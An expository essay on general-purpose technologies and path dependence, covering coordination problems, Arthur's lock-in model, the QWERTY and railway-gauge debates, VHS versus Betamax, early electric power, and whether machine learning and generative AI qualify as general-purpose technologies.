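# How competition between firms, governments and researchers, and path dependence, shape general-purpose technologies

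## What general-purpose technologies are and what pushes their development

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the usual examples. Economists shorten the term to GPT, which is unrelated to the GPT ("generative pre-trained transformer") in the names of OpenAI's models. A general-purpose technology can usually develop in more than one direction, and economists and historians have long argued about what determines the direction and how fixed it becomes.

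Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the standard definition of a general-purpose technology in 1995, in *General Purpose Technologies: 'Engines of Growth'?*. It has three parts. The first is use in a wide range of industries. Electricity, for example, first powered street lighting and street railways, and later washing machines and refrigerators. The second is continued improvement, as with computers, which engineers use to design the chips for better computers. The third is complementary innovation, meaning the changes in products, skills or organisation that a technology needs before it delivers its benefits. For example, large trading firms developed the joint-stock company to finance the voyages of three-masted sailing ships.

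A technology can be widely used without being general-purpose, as the light bulb example in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) shows. Nearly all work needs light, so the bulb mattered a great deal, but it stopped adding to growth once every workplace had bulbs. Suppose bulbs raised output per hour by a total of 2 per cent over twenty years. Annual growth would be a tenth of a percentage point higher for those twenty years and then return to its old rate, with output per hour remaining 2 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. A general-purpose technology raises growth for longer because each improvement to the core technology, and each invention by a user, brings another such gain before the earlier ones have run out. Baily and colleagues distinguish "inventions of methods of invention", such as the compound microscope, which make research itself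 more efficient and can therefore produce a lasting increase in the growth rate.

### Why development can be too slow

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also consider why such a valuable technology might arrive late. In their model, the producer of the core technology chooses its quality, *z*, and a user industry chooses how much effort, *T*, to put into its own inventions. A higher *z* makes extra *T* more worthwhile, and a higher *T* enlarges the market for a better core technology, so each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

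An example with invented numbers illustrates the first problem. Suppose a motor maker can spend 6 on a better motor, and mill owners can spend 6 on machinery to suit it. If both spend, they gain 20 between them; if only one does, neither gains anything. With an even split, each side clears 4. But whoever invests first risks losing 6, so each side invests only if it expects the other to, and "both invest" and "neither invests" are both stable outcomes. If the mills instead keep 15 of the 20, the maker gets 5 for an outlay of 6, so it stays out even when it is certain that the mills will invest. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, note that this feedback can reinforce either investment or delay.

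The second problem arises among the users. In a simple example, ten industries can each redesign their work around the motor at a cost of 6. A redesign is worth 5 to the industry that makes it. It also enlarges the market for motors, which leads to better motors worth 1 to each of the other nine industries. An industry acting alone would lose 1, so it does nothing, even though its redesign would bring the economy as a whole 14. An agreement to redesign together would also be hard to maintain, because an industry that sat out while the other nine went ahead would gain 9, compared with a net 8 if it joined.

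So the technology comes later, and in a poorer state, than its total benefits would justify. This shortfall is relative to an ideal in which somebody coordinates everyone, and the theory alone is not enough to estimate its size in a real case. The theory also leaves out the choice between rival kinds of technology, because *z* is a single scale running from worse to better. A buyer large enough to guarantee a market, or a company that controls both the core technology and its main use, can end the waiting, and will presumably do so with the kind that suits its own purposes.

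### Path dependence and lock-in

Path dependence means that the outcome of a process depends on the order of past events, not only on present costs and preferences. The economic historian Douglas Puffert stresses in his survey of the subject that explaining such an outcome therefore requires looking at its history. Lock-in is a state in which users or producers stay with one option because switching on their own would cost them more than they would gain.

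A factory may keep an outdated machine because it has already paid for it, then buy a better one when the old one wears out. Lock-in can persist even after every piece of the original equipment has been replaced. In the 1980s, the economist Paul David named three conditions that together produce it: the parts of a system have to fit one another, people gain from using the same technique as others, and equipment or training is expensive to write off. Piecemeal change then fails because the new part does not fit the old ones, while a complete change requires many people to switch at once. W. Brian Arthur, the other founder of the theory, built a model in which chance early adoptions can decide which technology wins.

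Path dependence can mean a weak claim or a strong one, and the two need different evidence. The weak claim is that another option would have won if early events had gone differently, which can be true even if the winner is as good as the loser. The strong claim is that an inferior option can win and remain the winner.

In 1995, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked the strong claim about path dependence, mainly by dividing path dependence into three degrees. In the first degree, history shapes the outcome but leaves nobody worse off. For example, a country might drive on the left because of an old custom. In the second, the outcome is worse than an imaginable alternative, but people could not have foreseen this, or the cost of arranging the alternative exceeds the benefit. In the third, a better outcome was available at a cost worth paying, and people failed to take it. Liebowitz and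 Margolis held that only the third degree counts as a market failure, and that nobody had demonstrated a case of it.

They argue that such an error creates an opportunity for profit. If an option will be better once many people use it, its owner can sell it below cost at first to attract early users, then raise the price. This works only if somebody can foresee which option will turn out better, and somebody owns it or has another way of bringing the adopters together.

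David replied that the third degree is incoherent. Puffert's answer is more useful. He argues that the cases David and Arthur had in mind mostly involve poor foresight, so nobody could have applied the remedy. He also points out that the three degrees leave out how rewards are distributed. The choice of standard can make one firm rich and ruin another, even if either firm's design would have served the public equally well.

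Liebowitz and Margolis are probably right that a known, fixable mistake rarely lasts. But in the early years of a general-purpose technology, a mistake is hard to recognize because the technology's eventual payoff depends on inventions that other industries have not yet made, and hard to fix because its adopters are scattered across the economy. A strong claim of path dependence that holds up in such a case will usually be of the second degree, meaning that an inferior option won and those who chose it had no good way of knowing it was inferior.

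### Companies, governments and effects nobody planned

While a general-purpose technology could still develop in several directions, company incentives are one influence on which it takes. A company prefers the version it can charge for, but charging for a general-purpose technology is difficult. *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, 2022) draws on management research which finds that the profits often go to whoever owns the complementary assets, the things users need alongside the invention, while the inventor may earn little. That gives a firm a reason to favour designs that tie users to something it owns, such as a patent, a network or a source of supply, even though engineers may have no reason to prefer those designs.

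Governments have different interests from firms. A state may want a military advantage, a domestic industry or a supply that a rival cannot cut off, and it can pay for a design that no private buyer would have chosen. It can also set a standard or forbid a use. Researchers have their own aims, such as funding and credit for being first. They often make the earliest choices, but they generally need a company or a state to develop the work further.

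General-purpose technologies also have social effects that nobody planned. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey note in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* that people invented computers and the internet for specific uses and recognised their wider reach only later. Modern information technology made social media possible, and social media are changing how people conduct politics. Such effects can in turn shape the technology, because habits, skills and whole occupations form around one version of it and make other versions harder to adopt.

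These pressures overlap in any actual history. Separating them requires asking who wanted what, which early event affected the outcome, what kept that outcome in place, and whether anyone later reversed it.

The last of those questions runs into the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but people cannot yet foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are plain, the technology has become part of the economy and changing it is slow and expensive. Paul David made a similar point about markets, where lock-in can happen before anyone knows the payoffs of the different paths. Managers face a similar problem because, according to Goldfarb and colleagues, the usual methods identify a general-purpose technology only after the decisions that shaped it have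 been made.

The Collingridge dilemma is a tendency, and its strength varies with the technology. A technology made of small, separate units is easier to revise than a network in which every part must match. Collingridge therefore advised decision-makers to prefer options whose mistakes they could correct cheaply, since he expected foresight to fail.

### Whether AI qualifies

By the late 2010s, economists were calling machine learning (software that learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules) a general-purpose technology. Goldfarb and colleagues objected that such claims were generally based only on widespread interest, and they looked for evidence on all three properties. They searched about 202 million online US job advertisements from January 2010 to October 2019 for those asking for skills in any of 21 emerging technologies. They measured breadth of use with a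 Gini coefficient across industries, which is 0 if the advertisements are evenly spread and 1 if a single industry has them all. They used the number and share of research jobs as a proxy for continued improvement, and a second Gini coefficient, for research jobs only, as a proxy for invention by users.

In 2019 machine learning had the most research advertisements of the 21 technologies, and the most even spread of them across industries. It ranked fifth for breadth of use, behind telecommunications, robotics, cloud computing and service-oriented architecture, a style of software design. The same analysis of the 2010 figures would not have singled it out. Machine learning was also hard to separate from related technologies. In 2019, 54 per cent of advertisements for natural language processing and 36 per cent of those for data science also mentioned it, so Goldfarb and colleagues treat the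 whole cluster as the candidate and call it "relatively likely" to be a general-purpose technology.

They checked the method against patents. Technologies with many research job advertisements, and whose advertisements were widely spread, also tended to have more patents, in more patent classes, and the advertisements helped to predict patenting five years later. The share of research jobs, however, moved in the opposite direction from the patent measures. A bigger weakness, which they admit, is that the method ranks technologies but sets no threshold for counting as general-purpose. Advertisements also show only what employers hope to do, and a researcher who uses machine learning is not necessarily improving it.

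Those data stop three years before ChatGPT. Studies of generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, tentatively conclude that it is a general-purpose technology. *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, a paper for the OECD by Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025), finds that it "appears to exhibit" all three properties. Baily and colleagues go further and class it as both a general-purpose technology and an invention in the method of invention. They cite field studies in which call-centre staff became 14 per cent more productive and programmers finished tasks 56 per cent faster, but also a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 80 per cent of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. Their later article, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026), still describes the effect on labour productivity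 as uncertain. AI is clearly improving and its use is spreading, but complementary innovation remains in doubt. Historically, this has also been the slowest of the three to develop, as when factories took decades to reorganise around electricity.

In 2021, Vannuccini and Prytkova said it was "premature" to call AI a general-purpose technology. They see it as a large technical system, closer to an infrastructure than to a single invention, because it consists of algorithms, computing power, data and the setting it operates in, each with its own suppliers, rules and pace of change. One of their premises is out of date, because they described neural networks as tied to single tasks, with rare exceptions, and a single model can now write code, translate and analyse images. Their description of AI as a system has held up better. If they are right, lock-in in AI could occur in the chips or the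 data as easily as in the algorithms, and researchers who study only the algorithms would miss it.

The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that "general-purpose technology" is a useful category. Bekar and colleagues quote two counterexamples he gave in 2011: the cotton gin, which had enormous consequences despite having a single purpose, and the felt-tipped pen, which is used in every trade but barely improved on what people had before. They reply that the pen fails their own longer, six-part definition, which requires that a technology have no close substitutes. The theory also allows specialised machines such as the cotton gin to have large effects.

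In their reply, Bekar and colleagues successfully rebut the example of the pen, but on the cotton gin they concede most of Field's point, that the category does not pick out the inventions that mattered most. They accept that the boundary is a matter of degree, like the line between capital-intensive and labour-intensive industries, which economists find useful without being able to say exactly where it falls. On their account, the computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, and people can reasonably disagree about when in between it became one. AI may be at a similar intermediate stage. Whether or not it already qualifies, one can look directly for the two coordination problems and David's conditions for lock-in.

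## How an early lead can become permanent: the model, keyboards and railway gauges

Economic models usually assume that an option becomes less attractive as more people adopt it. Hydroelectric power fits this assumption, because once a country has dammed its best rivers, each further dam yields less for the money. But many technologies become more attractive with adoption, either because engineers improve them with use, as they did with nuclear reactors, or because users gain from being compatible with one another. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) analyses what happens when two such technologies compete. Arthur recalls in *Increasing Returns* that four leading journals rejected the paper over six years before it was published in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

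### Arthur's model

In Arthur's model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters enter the market one at a time, as their old machines wear out, and each picks A or B and keeps it. Half of the adopters, called R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, called S, naturally prefer B. An observer cannot tell whose machine will fail next, so the next adopter is equally likely to be an R or an S. Arthur calls the accidents that determine this order "historical small events".

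An adopter's payoff is a basic preference plus a gain for each earlier adopter of the same technology. If n_A people have already chosen A and n_B have chosen B, and each earlier adopter adds r to the payoff of an R and s to the payoff of an S, the payoffs are:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R adopter | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S adopter | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

An S adopter's basic preference is for B, so b_S is larger than a_S. The same adopter will nevertheless take A once

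a_S + s·n_A > b_S + s·n_B,

which rearranges to

n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S)/s.

The left-hand side is A's lead, and the right-hand side is S adopters' preference for B divided by their gain from each earlier adopter. Once A's lead exceeds that value, both R and S adopters choose A, so every choice adds to the lead and no later run of S adopters can reverse it. Likewise, R adopters choose B once B's lead exceeds (a_R − b_R)/r.

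Suppose each kind of adopter has a basic preference of 10 for its favourite technology and 8 for the other, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1. The critical lead is then (10 − 8)/0.1, or 20. If 70 people have chosen A and 49 have chosen B, A leads by 21. The next S adopter gets 8 + 7 = 15 from A and 10 + 4.9 = 14.9 from B, and so chooses A, as will every later adopter of either kind.

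Until then, each adopter raises or lowers the lead by one with equal probability, like a running count of heads minus tails. The average time to a decision can be worked out from the square of the lead. A lead of d becomes either d + 1 or d − 1, and the average of those two squares is d² + 1, so each adopter raises the square by 1 on average. The market is decided when one side leads by 21, which makes the square 441. From an even start, a decision therefore takes 441 adopters on average, although it could take only 21 if they were all of one kind.

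In this example each technology has an even chance of winning, but a stronger preference on one side would change the odds. If R adopters valued A at 11 instead of 10, B would need a lead above 30 to win them over, while A would still need a lead above 20 to win over the S adopters. A would then win about 60 per cent of the time. Someone who knew all the preferences could calculate these odds but could not predict which technology would win.

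Under constant returns, where r and s are zero, R adopters always take A and S adopters always take B. The lead still fluctuates, but it shrinks as a share of all adopters. After 10,000 adopters it will typically be around 100, which leaves each technology with close to half the market. Under diminishing returns, with each earlier adopter subtracting 0.1, R adopters switch to B when A leads by more than 20, and S adopters switch to A when B does. Neither technology can therefore get more than 21 ahead, and the shares again settle near a half. The order of arrivals decides the winner only under increasing returns. Even then, the two technologies can share the market if the benefits of further adoption run out early enough.

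The model also implies that the subsidy needed to revive a losing technology grows with its rival's lead. When A leads by 21, a subsidy of a little over 0.1 would bring the next S adopter back to B. When A leads by 100, that adopter gets 8 more from A than from B, so the subsidy would have to exceed 8. Arthur warns that a subsidy large enough to revive the loser may drive out the winner. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, report a similar pattern in computer simulations of the model. Changing the strength of the network effect, even by orders of magnitude, usually left the winner in place. When they forced a change with still larger alterations, the market generally went all the way over to the other technology, and only a large enough market returned to a balance. They argue that a break-out usually needs a force outside the market and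 the technology, such as a political decision.

### When everybody chooses the worse option

In the example with R and S adopters, neither technology is better for everyone. Arthur built a second case to show that increasing returns can also produce a poor result. All adopters are now identical. A is worth 10 to the first of them and B only 4, but B improves three times as fast:

| Earlier adopters of that technology | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
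|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 90 | 19 | 31 |

The first adopter chooses A. The second would get 10.1 from A and 4 from B, so also chooses A, as does everyone after. Over 100 adopters, the payoffs from A total 1,495, whereas B would have given 1,885 had all 100 chosen it. No chance event is involved, and each adopter makes the best choice available at the time.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis object that the result depends on what adopters know and on whether early users share in later gains. If all users benefit as the technology spreads, know the table and expect more than 30 people to adopt, they can all choose B from the start. But knowing the table may not be enough if people have to choose without seeing one another's decisions, because anyone who expects the others to choose A still does best by choosing A.

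If early users never receive the later gains, everyone would prefer to wait, and it is unclear why anyone adopts at all. Liebowitz and Margolis again answer that an owner can subsidise the first users. In their example, two cities compete for firms that benefit from being near one another, and the landowner in the city with better prospects can afford to offer the first firms cheaper leases.

Arthur explicitly assumed technologies that nobody owns or promotes, so the objection only limits where his result applies. Whether his result applies in a given case depends on the history. Nobody owned the standard typewriter keyboard or the standard railway gauge.

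### The keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the keyboard the best-known example of lock-in. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. In his machine, metal typebars swung upwards and struck the paper from below, out of the typist's sight. When a bar jammed near the printing point, each further keystroke printed the same letter, and the typist found out only on lifting the carriage. Sholes spent six years changing the original alphabetical layout to reduce the jams. Remington, an arms manufacturer, took over production in 1873, and its mechanics completed the layout called QWERTY after its top row.

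QWERTY's lead was small at first. The machine cost $125, the business was close to bankruptcy in 1878, and probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines existed in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Other manufacturers soon sold typewriters that had no typebars and so could not jam in the same way. Some of these had the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held the letters DHIATENSOR, enough to write more than 70 per cent of English words.

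David's explanation is based on touch typing, or typing with all the fingers from memory, which appeared in the late 1880s and was adapted from the start to Remington's keyboard. Businesses bought the machines but had little reason to pay for training that a worker could take to another firm. Typists therefore learned the layout they expected to find in offices, and offices bought the layout that typists knew. Each new QWERTY typist or machine raised the value of the others, as in Arthur's model.

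Manufacturers could also now fit almost any keyboard to their machines cheaply, while retraining typists became more expensive as their number grew. Manufacturers therefore adapted their machines to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main producers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option, just as the mechanical reason for the layout was disappearing.

David concluded that the industry's early standard was "the wrong system". His main evidence was the keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey designed in the 1930s. He cited US Navy experiments in the 1940s in which typists' gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining them within ten days of full-time work.

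In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak's layout. Puffert accepts much of their case. They showed that the experiments behind the dramatic claims for Dvorak were unreliable, and the trials they preferred suggest that retraining a QWERTY typist would never be worthwhile. The ergonomic studies they cite found an advantage for Dvorak of at most 2 to 6 per cent. The ergonomics specialist Donald Norman estimated about 10 per cent from several later studies. Both estimates are far below the 20 to 40 per cent in the Apple advertisement that David quoted.

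The Apple IIc of the 1980s had a built-in switch that converted the keyboard to something close to Dvorak's layout, so its owner could change without buying another machine. David doubted that many people would use it. Even when changing the layout is free, people still have to relearn it, and a gain of a few per cent is presumably too small to persuade them, especially if they also use other people's keyboards.

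Liebowitz and Margolis were less successful in explaining how QWERTY won. They showed that typists using other keyboards had also won speed contests, which counts against popular stories about a single famous victory, but David had given such a contest only a modest role, as proof that touch typing worked. Liebowitz and Margolis also suggested that manufacturers could have trained typists on rival layouts as part of a sale, but Puffert points out that they offered no evidence of any doing so in the years that mattered. David had shown that independent schools and manuals taught touch typing on QWERTY first.

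More recent archival work makes the original choice look less accidental. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) examines about 600 letters, patent papers and other documents of Sholes and his backer James Densmore. It also describes a test of how well QWERTY suited the early machine, whose neighbouring typebars jammed if a typist struck them in succession. Sholes had put letters that rarely meet in English words on neighbouring bars. In the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, letters on neighbouring bars follow one another only 146 times under QWERTY. Dvorak's layout on the same machine would have produced 2,358 such pairs, about 16 times as many.

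Galbraith and Kay argue that Sholes and Densmore kept this principle as a trade secret. Their 1878 patent includes a drawing of the keyboard but does not claim the layout. The evidence for a deliberate secret is thin, since it rests partly on how rarely the letters mention keyboard design. In one of the few that do, from November 1872, Densmore wrote that the latest change of layout made "little or no difference", though he thought it better for all machines to be alike. The layout entered the public domain, so rival manufacturers could copy it.

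The test refutes the idea that QWERTY was a bad design in 1873. It does not affect David's main point, which was that a layout that made sense for one machine's mechanism became the standard for later machines without that mechanism's problem.

Part of the remaining dispute is over which degree of path dependence David claimed. Liebowitz and Margolis read him as asserting the third degree, an avoidable error, because he repeated the navy's ten-day figure and blamed "decentralized decision making" for keeping the wrong system in place. Puffert thinks they built too much on part of one sentence, which may have meant only that a joint switch would be expensive to organise. David replied in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* that the policy implications of path dependence are subtler than his critics suppose and usually quite different. But Liebowitz and Margolis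 had good reason to attack the navy figure, because if it had been right, employers would have been ignoring a very large and easy profit. Without that figure, the keyboard is at most a second-degree case with a small loss.

Laboratory evidence also favours the critics. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan (2009) ran experimental markets to see how often participants would stay with an inferior product, and found no instance of it. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes their conclusion that the danger lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. The result weakens the claim that people readily get stuck with a product they can see is worse, but it has less bearing on cases where nobody yet knows which product is better, or where switching means retraining an entire occupation.

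### Video recorders, where companies owned the standards

In home video, companies owned the rival standards, and the early lead came largely from their strategies. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 with cassettes that recorded for one hour. JVC chose a larger cassette for its VHS system, which allowed two hours. In 1977 RCA began selling a VHS machine that recorded for four hours, long enough for a football game, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States. Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that buyers got what they wanted, and present good evidence that Betamax was not the better system for home use.

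Puffert draws on a study by Michael Cusumano and colleagues, who found that playing time was only part of the reason VHS beat Betamax. JVC had shared VHS with several large competitors, and the group quickly built a lot of manufacturing capacity, while Sony proceeded without major partners. Suppliers and distributors then backed VHS partly because they saw others doing so. Film rental became important only later, when VHS already had a strong lead, and it finally drove Betamax off the market. Owning the formats gave the companies a reason to look ahead, as Liebowitz and Margolis say it should, but it did not stop network effects from turning a lead of a few years into complete control of the market.

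### Railway gauges

Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a better documented case of path dependence than the keyboard. More than half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. The British engineer George Stephenson knew this gauge from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle and used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. Early builders in Britain, continental Europe and North America took that line as their model. Stephenson's rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert argues that the world's gauges would have been different if those rivals had won, or if Stephenson had learned his trade at almost any other mine.

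Engineers have usually thought a broader gauge better. From the late 1830s, locomotive builders found it hard to fit more powerful engines between Stephenson's rails, and railways in several new regions adopted broad gauges. Better locomotive design soon removed most of the advantage. From the 1860s other promoters chose narrow gauges, which allow tighter curves and so need fewer bridges and tunnels in rough country. In each new region the choice depended on who happened to be in charge and what engineers believed at the time. Later lines nearly always copied the gauge of the railway they connected with, even if their own engineers preferred another.

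The standard gauge may therefore be slightly too narrow, but railway engineers do not think the improvement would be worth the cost of conversion. A much greater cost came from having several gauges at once. Wherever two met, the railways had to move passengers and freight to another train or adapt the wheels. Early builders served local needs and did not foresee long-distance traffic. By the 1870s North America had six gauges in wide use.

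These conditions are close to those of Arthur's model, since nobody owned a gauge and foresight was poor. Unlike in the model, the benefits of compatibility were mainly local, because a railway gains most from matching its neighbours. Different gauges could therefore become standard in different regions, and incompatibility became a problem only when the regional networks grew large enough to meet.

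In Britain the main conflict was between Stephenson's gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches and the Great Western Railway's 7-foot gauge. In the mid-1840s, government commissioners found that the broad-gauge trains were faster, but they recommended the narrower gauge because it already covered far more of the country. The Gauge Act of 1846 then required new passenger lines in Great Britain to use the narrower gauge. The Act allowed exceptions, including for the Great Western, and did not make the company convert its existing track immediately. The Great Western kept some broad-gauge track until 1892.

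In the southern United States, the railways made the change themselves. Most of them used a 5-foot gauge, which cut them off from the northern network. Over about two days from 31 May 1886, they converted roughly 13,000 miles of track to 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to the northern standard for trains to run on both. Workers could do most of the job by moving one rail three inches inwards. The railways had agreed the date and the new gauge in advance. A company converting alone would have gained a connection to the North but lost the one to its southern neighbours.

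The economist Daniel Gross studied freight between the North and the South, which could also travel by steamship. He found that the conversion moved a large share of the traffic from ships to railways but did not change total shipments or freight prices on these routes. His explanation is that a cartel set the rates for both the railways and the steamship lines. The cartel made it easier to agree on a conversion and let its members keep the savings. The railways escaped the lock-in, but shippers benefited more from better service than from lower prices.

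A railway gauge was easier to change than a keyboard because far fewer people had to agree. A few dozen companies controlled most of the southern track, and they already negotiated over rates and through traffic. They could also see the cost of incompatibility at every junction. Typists were scattered across thousands of offices, and they would still have needed retraining even if manufacturers had agreed on a new layout.

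Puffert found that countries resolved much of the worst diversity in railway gauges fairly quickly, but that it persisted where separate networks had grown large before the value of joining them became clear. Spain kept its own gauge because conversion would have cost an estimated $5 billion. Australia and India made substantial progress only about a century after the problem arose. Even when regions agreed on a single gauge, they always chose one of the earliest in use.

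Britain's small nineteenth-century coal wagons remained in use until the middle of the twentieth century, mostly because collieries and other private owners, not the railways, controlled them. Replacing only some of the wagons would have saved little, since the railways needed most of the fleet to be modern before they could run it efficiently. The law made coordination harder by obliging the railways either to carry the old wagons at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. Puffert cites estimates by the historian Peter Scott that full replacement would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent and earned society a return of about 24 per cent.

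Another historian, Van Vleck, had defended the small wagons as a convenient way to deliver small loads, but Scott found that few coal users benefited from them. Liebowitz and Margolis said nobody had demonstrated a large, avoidable and lasting loss, and this case comes close. It may still fall short of their third degree, because Scott did not estimate the cost of changing the ownership rules. After the Second World War the government nationalised the railways and the collieries, and replacement of the wagons soon followed.

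## Electric power: rival currents, utility monopolies and slow factories

Electricity supply began much as the railways had, with incompatible systems that each served its own district. Electrical companies joined their systems more easily than the railways of the American South had, because an inventor built a machine that converted one kind of current into the other.

### Edison, Westinghouse and their financiers

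Thomas Edison opened a power station on Pearl Street in Lower Manhattan in 1882. It supplied direct current, which flows in one direction, at 110 volts. Edison kept the voltage low because he found that higher voltages made his lamps unsteady and electric shocks more dangerous. But current at 110 volts could not travel economically for more than about a mile, so the station could not serve the New Yorkers uptown who were asking for electric light.

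A wire delivers power equal to the voltage times the current, but it loses power as heat equal to its resistance times the square of the current. Sending 110 kilowatts takes 1,000 amperes at 110 volts but only 100 amperes at 1,100 volts, so the same wire wastes a hundredth as much power at the higher voltage. A supplier could instead accept the old loss and use a hundredth of the copper, which was expensive. Customers still needed a low voltage for their lamps. The transformer, the cheap device for changing voltage, works only with a current that keeps varying, such as alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second.

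George Westinghouse, an inventor and manufacturer, hired William Stanley to perfect a transformer and installed his first alternating-current system in Buffalo in 1886. He sold systems at low prices to town governments and large companies. According to Schenectady History, in 1888 he acquired a key patent from Nikola Tesla, who had invented an alternating-current motor.

Edison's patents and factories, and the local companies that used his equipment, depended on direct current, so he campaigned against alternating current as a danger to the public. His staff electrocuted dogs, calves and horses with it, and New York used it in 1890 for the first official electrocution of a prisoner. After a series of deaths from overhead wires in the city, Edison wrote, "My personal desire would be to prohibit entirely the use of alternating currents." A ban would have removed his competitors. High voltage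 is dangerous with either current, and the obvious remedy was to bury the wires, but Edison argued against that too.

Edison also had commercial doubts, some of them reasonable. He told the financier Henry Villard that alternating current was "not worth the attention of practical men". He thought transformers wasted too much energy, and he expected the profits to come from motors, for which alternating current was then poorly suited. Paul David has suggested that the campaign was a delaying action that protected the value of Edison's holdings while he sold out of the industry.

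The financiers cared less about which current won. In 1892 a group that included J. P. Morgan merged Edison's manufacturing company with Thomson-Houston, a competitor that already made alternating-current equipment, to form General Electric. Edison withdrew, and the new company sold equipment for both currents. Westinghouse also depended on bankers, having nearly gone bankrupt in the credit crisis of 1890. In 1896 General Electric and Westinghouse's company agreed to share patents, which ended years of expensive lawsuits.

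### The rotary converter

Direct current kept growing after the promoters of the Niagara Falls power project chose alternating current in the 1890s, a decision that many engineers thought had settled the contest. Sales of both rose quickly after 1900. Direct current kept growing mainly because of trams, which had kept electrical manufacturers in business through the depression of the 1890s. Trams ran on direct-current motors, which pull hard from a standstill and run easily at different speeds, whereas Tesla's alternating-current motor was weak at starting. The short range of direct current also hardly mattered in city centres, where customers were close together.

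The rotary converter, a single machine that worked as both an alternating-current motor and a direct-current generator, let companies combine the two systems. Charles Bradley patented it in the late 1880s. A company could generate alternating current in one large station outside a city, send it in at high voltage, and convert it to direct current in the old neighbourhood stations, so customers kept their lamps, lifts and trams. Even Niagara's largest customers converted its alternating current to direct current.

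David and Bunn (1991), in *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux*, the French version of a 1988 article, use the converter as their main example of a gateway technology, a device or standard that lets incompatible systems work together. They connect it with the spread of alternating current and the displacement of direct current in American power supply between 1890 and 1910. The converter could work in either direction, but Berg (1988), summarising their argument in *Technical Standards and Technological Change in the Telecommunications Industry*, observes that its effect favoured alternating current.

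The likely reason is that alternating current was better for generating and sending power, while much of direct current's strength lay in equipment people already owned. The converter let a direct-current company bring in cheap power from a distance and close its old generators, while keeping everything else until it wore out. Otherwise, the company would have had to replace its network and its customers' motors together. The converter also made the two systems compatible, so a customer no longer had to follow the earlier adopters. This kept Edison's early lead from becoming permanent, as an early lead can in Arthur's model.

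Alternating current already had the advantage over long distances, so the converter probably sped up its success more than it caused it. The converter also let direct current stay in use longer. Berg notes that a gateway between two systems can weaken the incentive to agree on a single standard, and New York's power company did not cut off its last direct-current customers in Manhattan until 2007.

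### Why central stations beat private plants

Whichever current utilities used, a factory, hotel or office block could still run its own generators. Such an "isolated plant" needed no wires under the street and could heat the building with its waste steam. According to official historical statistics, utilities generated only about two-fifths of American electricity in 1902, and about seven-tenths in 1920.

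Samuel Insull did more than anyone to bring about this change. He had been Edison's private secretary before taking over Chicago Edison in 1892. His central idea was the load factor, the average demand on a power station divided by its highest demand. Electricity was expensive to store, so a station needed enough generators for its busiest hour and had to pay for them all day.

Suppose a shopping street needs 100 kilowatts for four hours every evening, and a factory needs 100 kilowatts for eight hours every day. With separate plants they need 200 kilowatts of generators between them. A shared station needs only 100, because the two never draw power at the same time. If each kilowatt of capacity costs 12 cents a day to finance and maintain, the results are:

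| | Daily use (kilowatt-hours) | Load factor | Fixed cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops alone | 400 | 17% | 3 cents |
| Factory alone | 800 | 33% | 1.5 cents |
| Shared station | 1,200 | 50% | 1 cent |

Real customers' demand overlaps more than this, especially on winter afternoons, but the principle holds. Insull therefore looked for tram companies and factories whose demand peaked at different times from his lighting customers' demand. Large steam turbines, which his company adopted from 1903, lowered the cost further.

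A large station also needed a large territory and a lot of borrowed money. City councils often granted overlapping franchises for limited periods, and many reformers wanted cities to own the supply. In 1898, as president of the utilities' trade association, Insull proposed that state commissions should set prices and that each company should have a monopoly in its area. Most of his colleagues were unenthusiastic at first. Wisconsin and New York set up such commissions in 1907, and most other states followed within ten years.

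Progressive reformers, who disliked corrupt councils and feared big companies, also supported state commissions as a way to restrain both. But in *The Demand for State Regulation of the Electric Utility Industry* (1978), the economist Gregg Jarrell found evidence that regulation helped the utilities. He reported that the states that regulated early had begun with lower prices and profits than the others, and that both rose after regulation. That is hard to explain if the commissions' main purpose was to protect customers, although the early states may have differed in other ways.

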